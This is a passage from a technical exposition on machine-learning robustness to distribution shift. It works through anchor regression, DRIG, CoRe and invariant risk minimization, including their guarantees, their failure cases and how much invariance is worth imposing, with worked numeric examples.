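| V-REx | Risk | Environments and labels | Some environments are harder than others |
| Group DRO | Nothing; it minimises the largest training risk | Groups and labels | Test data lie outside all mixtures of the groups |
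| CoRe | Prediction for the same object | Labels and identifiers for some examples | Style never varies within a group |
| EIIL | Same as IRM, or nothing with group DRO | Labels and a reference model that relies on the nuisance feature | Reference model relies on the core feature |
| *ZIN* | Expected label given the features | Labels and additional information about each example | Additional information is unrelated to the nuisance feature or depends on the label |

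## How much invariance is worth imposing when shifts are limited?

A fully invariant rule discards whatever the nuisance feature would add to the prediction. In the regression example, this raises the risk from 0.94 to 15 as long as the instrument reading $X_2$ doesn't change. That increase is acceptable if the reading could be off by a million. But if we know the reading is never off by more than 4, we can do better than both the pooled rule and the rule that uses only the cause $X_1$.

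### The best weight for a limited shift

Suppose that future readings may be too high or too low by at most $d$. Give $X_2$ a weight of $b$ and $X_1$ a weight of $1-b$. (Any other weight on $X_1$ leaves some of $X_1$ in the error and raises the risk.) With noise $U$ of variance 15 in $Y$ and noise $V$ of variance 1 in the instrument, a reading that is off by $d$ leads to the error $(1-b)U - bV - bd$. The risk is therefore

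$$
R = 15(1-b)^2 + b^2(1+d^2).
$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$
b = \frac{15}{16+d^2}, \qquad R = \frac{15(1+d^2)}{16+d^2}.
$$

| Largest shift $d$ we plan for | Weight on $X_2$ | Risk without a shift | Risk at a shift of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 4.45 | 7.97 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 11.39 | 13.06 |
| unlimited | 0 | 15 | 15 |

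At $d = 4$, the pooled rule and the $X_1$ rule both have a risk of 15, while the compromise has a risk of about 8. The weight on $X_2$ reaches zero only if the shift has no limit.

We don't need to know $d$ exactly. A rule planned for a shift of $d$ beats the $X_1$ rule when the square of the actual shift is below $16 + 2d^2$. The rule planned for a shift of 4 therefore beats the $X_1$ rule for shifts up to 6.9, and it beats the pooled rule for shifts above 2.3.

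### Anchor regression

In this calculation, we knew which feature would shift. *Anchor regression* proposes a method that learns the likely directions of shift from the training data. It requires an anchor, a recorded variable that may influence all the others but that none of them influences, such as the hospital or the day. If the anchor divides the data into environments with shares $w_e$, the method chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

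$$
\sum_e w_e\Big[\mathrm{Var}_e\big(Y - X^\top\beta\big) + \gamma\,\big(E_e[Y - X^\top\beta]\big)^2\Big].
$$

The first term is the variance of the errors within an environment, and the second is the square of their mean. With $\gamma = 1$, the two add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares on the pooled data. With $\gamma = 0$, the second term drops out and differences between environments in the mean error have no effect, which statisticians call partialling out the anchor.

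As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, anchor regression approaches instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects. Instrumental variables regression uses only the variation in $X$ that comes from an outside variable, and it assumes that this variable affects $Y$ only through $X$. Anchor regression also allows anchors that affect $Y$ or hidden variables directly, but *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) explains that the data may then no longer determine the causal effect.

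The main theorem is about prediction, so it doesn't need the causal effect. It assumes a linear system,

$$
\begin{pmatrix} X\\ Y\\ H\end{pmatrix} = B\begin{pmatrix} X\\ Y\\ H\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + MA,
$$

where $H$ contains hidden variables, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and $MA$ is the shift that the anchor $A$ causes. In a new environment, some other shift $v$ replaces $MA$. The theorem states that the objective above is exactly the largest risk over all shifts in the set

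$$
C^\gamma = \big\{v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\,E[AA^\top]\,M^\top\big\}.
$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that in every direction, the squared size of the new shift is at most $\gamma$ times the average squared training shift. The method therefore protects against shifts up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as a typical training shift, and only in directions along which the training environments differ.

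The proof uses the linearity of the system to write the prediction error as a weighted sum $u^\top(\varepsilon + v)$, where $u$ depends on $\beta$. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, so the expected squared error is $E[(u^\top\varepsilon)^2] + (u^\top v)^2$. The first term is the variance within environments. The second term's largest value over all $v$ in $C^\gamma$ is $\gamma$ times the average squared mean error in training, which is the penalty.

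In the regression example, suppose the noise in $X_1$ and $Y$ has variance 15 in both training environments, and the instrument reads 1 too high in one and 1 too low in the other. Anchor regression then minimises $15(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma b^2$, which is the earlier risk formula with $d^2 = \gamma$. Setting $\gamma = 16$ therefore gives the best rule for shifts of up to 4. In the original training environments, however, only the noise variances differ and all the means are zero, so the penalty is zero and anchor regression gives the pooled weights for any $\gamma$.

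### When the causal rule is too cautious

Hidden variables are another reason not to insist on the causal rule. In an example from *Anchor regression*, the anchor is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$
X \leftarrow A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,
$$

where $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising $X$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 1, so the causal weight is 1. But a high $X$ also suggests a high $H$, which makes a larger weight better for prediction. The weight that anchor regression chooses is $1 + 2/(\gamma+2)$. The table shows the risk when the anchor's contribution to $X$ is replaced by a fixed shift.

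| $\gamma$ | Weight on $X$ | Risk at shift 0 | Risk at shift 1.8 | Risk at shift 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (partialling out) | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| infinite (causal) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal rule has the lowest risk of the four only at the largest shift. It does not protect against shifts that act on $H$ instead of $X$. In a similar example with shifts on $H$, it did worse than the other three rules at every shift size.

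### The penalty weight in CoRe

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove a related result for CoRe, their within-group penalty. It covers general loss functions, but only approximately. Recall that $\mathcal F_\xi$ is the set of distributions whose style features have shifted by at most $\xi$, measured in squared standard deviations of the natural variation within a group. Their Theorem 2 states that

$$
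\sup_{F\in\mathcal F_\xi} E_F[\ell] \;=\; E_{F_0}[\ell] \;+\; \sqrt{\xi}\; E\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid Y, \mathrm{ID})}\Big] \;+\; O\big(\max\{\xi,\zeta\}\big),
$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $F_0$ is the training distribution, and $\zeta$ is an upper limit on the variance of style within a group. The middle term is a version of the CoRe penalty that uses the standard deviation of the loss, with the weight $\lambda = \sqrt\xi$. Someone who expects style to shift by three standard deviations should therefore set $\lambda$ to 3.

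Style varies within a group, and the resulting variation in the loss indicates how sensitive the loss is to style. Suppose the loss on pictures of one cow has slope $g$ with respect to the style features, whose covariance matrix is $\Sigma$. A small style shift $\delta$ changes the loss by about $g^\top\delta$. If $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is at most $\xi$, the largest possible change is $\sqrt{\xi}\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma g}$, and $\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma g}$ is approximately the standard deviation of the loss within the group.

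If the limit on shifts applies to each group separately, averaging over the groups gives the theorem's penalty, which is the average standard deviation. But the definition of $\mathcal F_\xi$ limits only the average squared shift, so the worst case can have larger shifts in the most sensitive groups. The same calculation then gives the square root of the average variance, which is at least as large as the theorem's penalty.

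Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen give two caveats. The first is that shifts and natural style variation must both be small, because the argument approximates the loss with a straight line. In an earlier example, a cow had a score of 3 and a loss of 0.05, and each unit of style shift lowered the score by 0.5. For a shift of one unit, the approximation gives a loss of 0.072, close to the true loss of 0.079. For a shift of 20 units, it gives 0.52, but the true loss is 7.

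The stated error term is also too loose to show when the approximation is good. The penalty is at most of order $\sqrt{\xi\zeta}$, which is never larger than $\max\{\xi,\zeta\}$, so the theorem allows an error as large as the penalty. The straight-line argument suggests a smaller error, of order $\zeta(\sqrt\xi + \xi)$ for a smooth loss. The penalty would then dominate this error if style varies little enough within groups.

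The second caveat is that the theorem concerns the whole population, while in practice we estimate the penalty from a sample, which affects the meaning of $\lambda$. In the earlier case of 50 pairs among 20,000 pictures, the single pictures dilute the penalty about 400 times, so the weight would have to be about $400\sqrt\xi$. The rule $\lambda = \sqrt\xi$ also doesn't apply when the penalty is on the variance of the score, as it is in most of their experiments.

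In anchor regression, the penalty grows with the square of the shift, but here it grows linearly because the shifts are of a different kind. Anchor regression assumes that the shift is independent of the noise, so the shift increases some errors and decreases others, and these changes cancel to first order. The shifts in $\mathcal F_\xi$ may depend on the label and individual, so they can increase every group's loss at once.

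### Changes in variance

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend anchor regression to environments that differ in more than their means. Their method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), takes the environment with the weakest interventions as a reference, with risk $R^0$, and minimises

$$
R^0(\beta) + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e\big(R^e(\beta) - R^0(\beta)\big),
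$$

where the weights $\omega_e$ add up to 1. With $\gamma = 0$ this is least squares on the reference environment, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is pooled training. Let $S^e$ be the matrix of expected squares and products of the noise terms in environment $e$. Shen and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, DRIG minimises the worst-case risk over all new noise $v$ with

$$
E[vv^\top] \preceq S^0 + \gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S^e - S^0).
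$$

If the environments differ only in their means, DRIG is the same as anchor regression. Otherwise, it can protect against shifts in more directions. Suppose the instrument's noise has variance 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, and its average reading doesn't shift. Anchor regression keeps the pooled weight of 15/17 at every $\gamma$. DRIG minimises $15(1-b)^2 + (1+\gamma)b^2$, so $\gamma = 16$ again gives the compromise weight of 15/32.

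But in the original environments, where the noise in $X_1$ and $Y$ has variance 10 and then 20, increasing $\gamma$ from 0 moves DRIG's weight on $X_2$ from 10/11 towards 1. The theorem still holds. It guarantees protection against more noise in $X_1$ and $Y$, the only changes in the training data, and an accurate instrument helps with those. If the instrument might be recalibrated, however, increasing $\gamma$ makes matters worse.

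Shen and colleagues also tested DRIG on measurements of gene activity in human cells. In each of ten training environments, experimenters had disrupted one of the measured genes, and in the test environments they had disrupted genes outside the dataset. The worst-case error fell as $\gamma$ increased and was fairly stable once $\gamma$ exceeded 5. The 50 test environments were those where least squares fitted to undisturbed cells did worst, so this result concerns only large shifts.

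### Rare shifts, single datasets and nonlinear models

A single $\gamma$ enlarges the protected set in every direction. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example with two inputs. In 90% of the data, the first input shifts by $\pm 1$, and in the other 10%, the second shifts by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs, so covering the rare shift requires $\gamma = 10$. The method then also guards against shifts of 3 in the first input, three times as large as any that input has in the data, so it predicts less well in the common environments.

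Londschien solves this by replacing the average squared mean error in the penalty with its average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of environments. When $\alpha = 0.1$, setting $\gamma = 1$ is enough to cover the rare shift. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the estimate less precise, and it has no benefit when the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian.

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, aim to work without recorded environments. If $Y$ is a function of its causes plus independent noise, the squared error of that function has the same average at every predicted value. Their penalty measures how far a predictor departs from this property. At a finite weight, the penalty protects against shifts that change how often different predictions occur but leave $P(Y\mid X)$ the same. It can't identify the cause in the regression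 example, because with Gaussian data the pooled least-squares errors are also independent of the predictions, which makes the penalty zero. When there are several environments, the penalty can be added to DRIG's, and this combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings on the gene data.

The link between $\gamma$ and the size of the shift is mostly an analogy for nonlinear models. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) use the anchor penalty to train ensembles of decision trees, and point out that the guarantee for linear models doesn't apply. They chose trees partly because a tree's prediction stays constant outside the range of the training data. Across nine intensive-care databases, the linear and tree versions helped most in the hospitals that differed most from the training data, as one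 would expect from a method that gives up some accuracy under small shifts to protect against large ones.

### How large will the next shift be?

None of these theorems determines what $\gamma$ or $\xi$ should be. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) suggests interpreting $\gamma$ as a multiple of the variation already seen. If readings have differed from the average by about 1 and we want protection up to 4, then $\gamma$ is $4^2 = 16$. An engineer or doctor might be able to choose $\gamma$ this way, though the choice is still a judgement about the future.

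Another way to choose $\gamma$ is to leave out one environment at a time and take the value with the lowest worst-case error on the omitted ones. *Anchor regression* recommends using a high quantile of the errors instead of the maximum. For Gaussian data, the $\gamma$ that minimises a given quantile of the risk across anchor values is the same quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is 3.84 for the 95% quantile. The paper advises against relying on this formula because real data are rarely Gaussian. In its test on bicycle rentals, with each day as an environment, the best $\gamma$ for the 90% quantile was about 2, compared with 2.7 from the formula, and lowered that quantile by 10% relative to least squares.

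Leaving out environments works only if future shifts resemble past ones. Londschien, for example, trained taxi-fare models on New York trips from July 2019 and tested them on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Focusing the penalty on the worst pickup zones lowered the error in the worst tenth of zones at a similar average error. But the comparison matched the settings by their average error in April 2020, which nobody could have known in July 2019.

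Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen describe the choice of $\lambda$ as somewhat subjective. One of their options is to start instead from the loss on ordinary validation data, and take the largest penalty that keeps this loss within a limit set in advance. In the regression example, if we accept a risk of 2 without a shift instead of 0.94, the weight on $X_2$ falls to 0.68, which is the best weight for shifts of up to about 2.5. We learn how much protection we can get within the limit, but not whether it will be enough.

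The size of the shift is easier to judge once some data from the new environment are available. Shen and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to predict patients' heart rates 48 hours after admission. It has new patients' inputs immediately but must wait for the outcomes. One version of DRIG sets $\gamma$ and the environment weights so that the averages of squares and products in the training data match those of the new patients, and it can do this before their outcomes are known.

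In the regression example, averaging $X_2 - X_1$ over 100 new patients would let us estimate a shift in the instrument to within about 0.4. We could then subtract the shift and keep the pooled weights, which is better than any compromise. But the average would also rise if the illness had become more severe for the same exposure, and subtracting the difference would then be a mistake. We would need outcomes from the new environment to distinguish the two cases.

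## When does invariance in the training environments fail to carry over?

Invariance across the training environments is useful only if it also holds in new ones. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. Their Theorem 9 assumes that

$$
Y^e = Z_1^e\cdot\gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e),
$$

where $Z_1$ contains the core features and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of them. The other features, $Z_2$, may be correlated with the noise in ways that change between environments. The model receives only $X$, a linear mixture of all the features with $d$ entries, from which a linear map can recover $Z_1$. Some weights $v^*$ on $X$ therefore reproduce $Z_1\cdot\gamma$ in every environment.

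Suppose we have found an invariant predictor with weights $v$, whose representation keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. Under the squared loss, half the gradient of the risk at $v$ is

$$
g^e = E\big[X^eX^{e\top}\big](v - v^*) - E\big[X^e\varepsilon^e\big].
$$

The representation has to discard the direction $g^e$ for every training environment, or else retraining the final classifier would lower the risk in one of them. But it discards only $d-r$ independent directions. If the gradients $g^e$ span more than $d-r$ dimensions at every wrong $v$, then $v^*$ is the only possible solution. Arjovsky and colleagues call this condition linear general position, and they also require more than $d - r + d/r$ environments. With 10 core features, 90 style features and a representation that keeps 10 combinations of them, the requirement is more than 100 environments.

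They also prove that, given enough environments, the condition fails only for a measure-zero set of matrices $E[XX^\top]$, so environments drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely satisfy it. But real environments need not vary in every way. In the three-variable regression used throughout, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, the training environments differ only in the noise variance $s$. At the wrong rule $\hat Y = 2X_1$, the gradient is $(s, 0)$, which points in the same direction for every $s$. The environments are therefore never in general position for $r = 1$, however many values of $s$ we collect.

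IRM nevertheless finds the right rule there with two environments, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suggest that in such problems, the average label for given features can match in both environments only if the features are the right ones.

### More style features than environments

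Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse classification with a model in which the label $y$ is 1 or $-1$ with fixed probabilities and the features are Gaussian:

$$
z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e).
$$

The core features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment, while those of the $d_e$ style features $z_e$ can change. The function $f$ produces the image from these features, and no two sets of features give the same image. Each of the $E$ training environments provides unlimited examples, so there is no sampling error.

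Suppose $f$ and the representation are linear. If $E > d_e$, every useful predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores style, apart from degenerate cases. If $E \le d_e$ and the style means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses style satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the best predictor that ignores style, so IRM prefers the one that uses style.

For example, suppose there is one core feature with mean 1 and two style features, all with variance 1. The style means are $(2, 1)$ in one training environment and $(1, 2)$ in the other. Each style feature's mean changes between environments, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both, so the best weight on the sum is also the same. A classifier that uses the core feature and the sum therefore satisfies the constraint exactly. Now suppose a new environment has style means $(-2, -1)$.

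| Features used | Error in both training environments | Error in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Sum of the style features | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Core and sum | 1.0% | 93.2% |

IRM picks the last classifier. Pooled training does too, because the two environments are mirror images and a linear model fitted to both gives the style features equal weights. A third training environment with means $(2, 2)$ would expose the problem, because the sum would have mean 4. One with means $(0, 3)$ would not, because the sum would still have mean 3. The theorem excludes this kind of coincidence.

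The second row shows that the failure can be worse than a slight reliance on style. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor using only style can satisfy the constraint and have lower error than the core predictor if the available style signal is stronger than the core signal. They think this is likely when there are far fewer environments than style features, as one would expect with photographs.

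Their requirement is still weaker than Theorem 9's. With 10 core and 90 style features, 91 environments are enough, regardless of the number of pixels. Theorem 9's requirement depends on the number of inputs, $d$. If a linear $f$ mapped the same 100 features to 10,000 pixels, the theorem would require more than 10,990 environments for $r = 10$. Even with that many, the general position condition could not hold, because the gradients would lie in a space of only 100 dimensions. Applying the theorem would first require reducing the pixels to 100 coordinates.

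A defender of IRM can reply that no other method could do better with the same data. In the example, the sum of the style features behaves exactly like a core feature in both training environments. The data would be the same if it really were a core feature, so only more environments or an extra assumption can distinguish the two cases. One alternative to more environments is to use pairs of pictures of the same object, as CoRe does. CoRe needs about as many grouped pictures as there are style features, and ninety extra photographs of animals already in the dataset are usually much easier to get than ninety new environments.

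Two environments can also be enough if there are only finitely many representations to choose from. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, consider environments controlled by a parameter, such as how often the colour matches the label. They assume finitely many possible inputs and labels, and probabilities that are analytic functions of the parameter, so their behaviour over a small range determines them everywhere. Under these assumptions, for almost every choice of two or more training environments, a predictor that satisfies IRM's exact constraint in training also satisfies it in all environments. With continuous Gaussian features, we could choose the sum to fit the two environments we had seen. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and a grouping that isn't invariant across all environments would satisfy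 the constraint in two of them only by coincidence.

The assumption that the probabilities change analytically with the parameter is essential. Kamath and colleagues also construct a family whose probabilities change continuously but not analytically. In that family, even infinitely many training environments from one part of the parameter's range give the wrong set of invariant predictors for the rest.

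### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

When the representation can be any nonlinear function, a near-zero IRM penalty gives even less protection. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that ignores style for nearly all training images but uses it for nearly all images from an environment that is different enough.

The construction relies on the fact that, when there are many style features, most pictures of one class from one environment lie at about the same distance from their average style. With 1,000 style features, each with a standard deviation of 1, that distance is about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$. By the paper's bound, fewer than one in ten trillion pictures lie further away than 39. The construction therefore places a ball of radius 39 around the average style of each class in each training environment. If a picture's style falls inside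 any ball, the predictor uses only the core features. Otherwise it uses core and style features with the weights that pooled training would give them.

Suppose the average of every style feature in a new environment is one standard deviation from its value at each training centre. The pictures then lie about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$ standard deviations from those centres, so nearly all are outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the link between style and label also reverses strongly enough, the paper's theorem gives an error of about 97.5% or more.

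The IRMv1 penalty for this predictor is very small because it is proportional to the square of the tiny probability that a training picture falls outside the balls, so no realistic penalty weight makes a difference. The number of examples needed to distinguish this predictor from the ideal one grows exponentially with $d_e$. The paper extends the result to several related objectives, including the penalty on the variance of risks.

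The theorem shows that the objective allows such a predictor, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds one. Training risk doesn't favour it much either, since it matches the ideal predictor on almost every training picture. The same construction would defeat most other training objectives, because data from one region can't determine what an unrestricted function does in another. Kamath and colleagues make the related point that the environments in this example barely overlap, which allows the representation to memorise them. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee for nonlinear IRM based only on low risk and a small penalty, so any guarantee has to restrict the functions or the environments.

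Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) propose such restrictions in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*. They assume that, given the label and environment, the latent features follow a distribution from a general exponential family, a broad class that includes Gaussians and allows the features to depend on each other. They also assume that the features produce the image in the same way in every environment, and that no unobserved variable affects both features and label. Their method, iCaRL, recovers the latent features with a generative model, looks for the direct causes of the label among them, and then trains a classifier on those causes. Under these assumptions, they claim a guarantee for nonlinear representations and classifiers.

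This shows that guarantees are not limited to linear models, but it replaces IRM's objective with a different procedure. Like invariant causal prediction, that procedure has nothing to select if the label causes the whole image.

### When IRMv1 accepts a predictor that IRM rejects

The failures described so far affect even the exact version of IRM. IRMv1 can also fail when the exact version succeeds, because it checks only one slope per environment. Kamath and colleagues show this with a model of Coloured MNIST that has two input bits. The label $Y$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, stands for the digit's shape and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The second bit, $X_2$, stands for colour and differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta$, which changes between environments.

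Let $\alpha = 0.1$ and let $\beta$ be 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments, so shape is the better clue in both. Write $a$ for the score when both bits are 1, and $b$ for the score when $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$. Flipping both bits flips the sign of the score. Under the squared loss, the slope in IRMv1 is zero if the average squared score equals the average of score times label, which gives

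$$
(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b .
$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so if the equation holds for two values of $\beta$, it holds for all of them. The terms that multiply $\beta$ must therefore balance separately, which requires

$$
(b - a)\big(0.8(a+b) - 1\big) = 0 .
$$

If $a = b$, the predictor ignores colour, and the remaining terms give a score of 0 or 0.8. These are the two solutions that the exact version of IRM allows. But $a + b = 1.25$ also satisfies the equation and gives two more solutions, one with $a = 0.96$ and $b = 0.29$ and the other with these values swapped. The table compares the relevant predictors, using half the squared error as the loss.

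| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.25$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as $\lambda \to \infty$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(Kamath and colleagues give the pooled predictor a loss of 0.28 at $\beta = 0.9$, but its scores imply 0.30.)

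IRMv1 selects the colour-dependent solution because that solution has a lower training loss. It relies on colour more than pooled training does, and increasingly so as $\lambda$ grows. In the three-variable regression, by contrast, a larger $\lambda$ shrinks the style weight. Adding environments of the same kind helps only if they raise the average $\beta$ above about 0.28, beyond which the exact solution has a lower training loss.

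The practical damage in this example is limited because all three predictors give the same sign as $X_1$. Their error rate is therefore 10% in every environment, and only their confidence differs. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same test loss, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately, as the two-bit model does.

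They also repeated the original Coloured MNIST experiment with the squared loss and 100 random settings for each method. IRMv1 did much better than pooled training. However, choosing its settings using only the training environments would have produced a predictor with a higher test loss than always predicting 0. Arjovsky and colleagues had used test accuracy to choose IRM's settings.

The result answers a question that Arjovsky and colleagues had left open, which was whether some non-invariant predictors pass both the risk term and the penalty. It counts against the penalty, not the principle of invariance. Comparing the average label at each score, instead of one slope over all scores, would easily catch the bad solution. Among inputs with a score of 0.29, for example, the average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. If the score is continuous, this check requires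 grouping similar scores, and each group needs enough examples from every environment.

### When several predictors are invariant

Even after finding all the truly invariant predictors, a learner must still choose among them. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$, so each feature alone gives an invariant predictor. No invariant predictor can use both, because their combined relation to the label changes across environments.

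The predictor based on $X_1$ always has a loss of 0.47. The predictor based on $X_2$ has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ ranges from $-1/6$ to $1/3$ and controls how often $X_2$ is zero. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the predictor based on $X_2$, whose loss can rise to 0.50 in other environments, compared with 0.47 for $X_1$.

Requiring the features and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment would select $X_1$ here. But no features can meet that requirement if the class frequencies change, and in other problems it allows only a constant prediction. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what we know about the possible environments. The harm in their example is also small, and it occurs because a feature becomes more or less informative, not because its relationship to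 the label breaks down.

### When the constraint is satisfied automatically

As noted earlier, the IRMv1 penalty is almost useless for a network with a very low training loss. With an exact fit, it is zero. For a predictor $\varphi$ and the squared loss, Kamath and colleagues write the zero-slope condition as

$$
E\big[(\varphi(X) - Y)\,\varphi(X)\big] = 0 \quad\text{in every environment.}
$$

In practice, we estimate this average from the training examples, and if $\varphi(x_i) = y_i$ for each of them, every term is zero.

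Measuring the penalty on new examples isn't enough by itself. Suppose one network has memorised the Coloured MNIST training images and classifies new ones by colour with 99.9% confidence. It is right for 80% of the new images in one environment and 90% in the other. A second network has also memorised the training images but classifies new ones by shape, with the same confidence, and is right for 75% in both environments. The penalty on new images, which is the sum of the squared slopes, is 2.4 for the colour network and 5.9 for the shape network, because both are overconfident and the shape network makes more mistakes.

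If we first rescale each network's scores to the single confidence level that best fits the two environments combined, the penalty becomes 0.015 for colour and zero for shape. Both the rescaling and the test need data that the network has not memorised.

The penalties of Yoshida and Slavakis, described earlier, are another proposed remedy. We can also prevent memorisation with a smaller network, strong regularisation or early stopping. On Coloured MNIST, IRM was far from fitting the training data perfectly, so its penalty was still active. A defender of IRM could therefore treat interpolation as a limit on how to train with the penalty, though a serious one for large networks that fit nearly all their training data.

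Even with unlimited data, where memorisation is impossible, the constraint can be satisfied automatically if the core feature determines the label. Let the core feature $C$ equal the label, which is 1 or $-1$, and let the style feature $S$ also be 1 or $-1$. The representation $C + \tfrac12 S$ is then 1.5 or 0.5 when the label is 1, and $-0.5$ or $-1.5$ when the label is $-1$. Each value determines the label in every environment, so the representation satisfies even the exact version of IRM.

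The representation also uses style. If $S$ changes to $-3$ for a picture with label 1, the representation becomes $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and the classifier gets the picture wrong. A representation of $C$ alone also has zero classification error in training, so neither invariance nor accuracy favours it. Invariance can favour $C$ alone when labels are noisy. In Coloured MNIST, shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, so adding colour to the representation changes the average label for given features, and the constraint can detect this change.

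One way to break the tie is to add an information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep less information about the input. If style agrees with the label 90% of the time, $C + \tfrac12 S$ contains 1.47 bits and $C$ only 1 bit, so the bottleneck favours $C$. But if $S$ also determines the label in every training environment, $S$ alone contains 1 bit too, and neither invariance nor the bottleneck distinguishes $C$ from $S$. A bottleneck that is too strong can also remove useful core features.

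If $S$ can only be 1 or $-1$, the classifier based on $C + \tfrac12 S$ is always right, so the constraint's failure to remove style does no harm.

### Finite samples

Invariance that holds exactly in the population rarely holds exactly in a finite sample. Kamath and colleagues consider three environments with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta$ equal to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both the exact version of IRM and its single-slope version learn the right predictor from these environments. They then change the probabilities slightly to imitate sampling error, for example from $(0.25, 0.1)$ to $(0.245, 0.105)$. With an infinite penalty, the single-slope version then learns to predict 0 for every input. A finite penalty leaves room for such errors, so $\lambda$ should grow with the number of examples, but not too fast.

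In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) analyse a version of IRM that allows for this by keeping the total squared slope below a small limit $\epsilon$. They compare how many examples this version and ERM need, and find that the result depends on the kind of shift.

Under covariate shift, IRM has no clear advantage over pooled training if the inputs cover the same range in every environment and the set of models contains the right function. Both methods then approach that function with similar numbers of examples.

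When style is an effect of the label, or a hidden variable influences both, ERM remains biased even with unlimited data. For the linear model of Theorem 9, with constant noise variance and sufficiently varied environments, Ahuja and colleagues prove that the squared distance between IRM's weights and the ideal ones is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of examples exceeds

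$$
\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},
$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate models and $L'$ limits the slope of the loss on any example. Halving the distance to the ideal weights means dividing $\epsilon$ by 4, which takes 16 times as many examples by this bound. The result extends to labels that are polynomials of the core features, but the number of environments then grows like $n^p$ for $n$ inputs and degree $p$. With 20 inputs and degree 3, that is on the order of 8,000 environments. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the proof of the linear result, which Ahuja and colleagues have since corrected, and they say that their main findings did not change.

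They tested these predictions on four versions of Coloured MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. In the covariate-shift version, they created the correlation between colour and label by selecting which images to include, and neither method was clearly better. IRM did better than ERM in the other three. But where a hidden variable caused the correlation, IRM's test error was still about 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for random guessing. These results support the defenders' claim that ERM's disadvantage can persist however much data we collect, but they also show that IRM may gain little in practice.

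*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) studies ordinary pooled training and claims that the number of examples needed from each environment falls towards a fixed minimum as the number of environments grows. The claim rests on a bound on the gap between the pooled classifier's training loss and that of the best classifier for each environment. This bound shrinks to zero as each environment gets more data.

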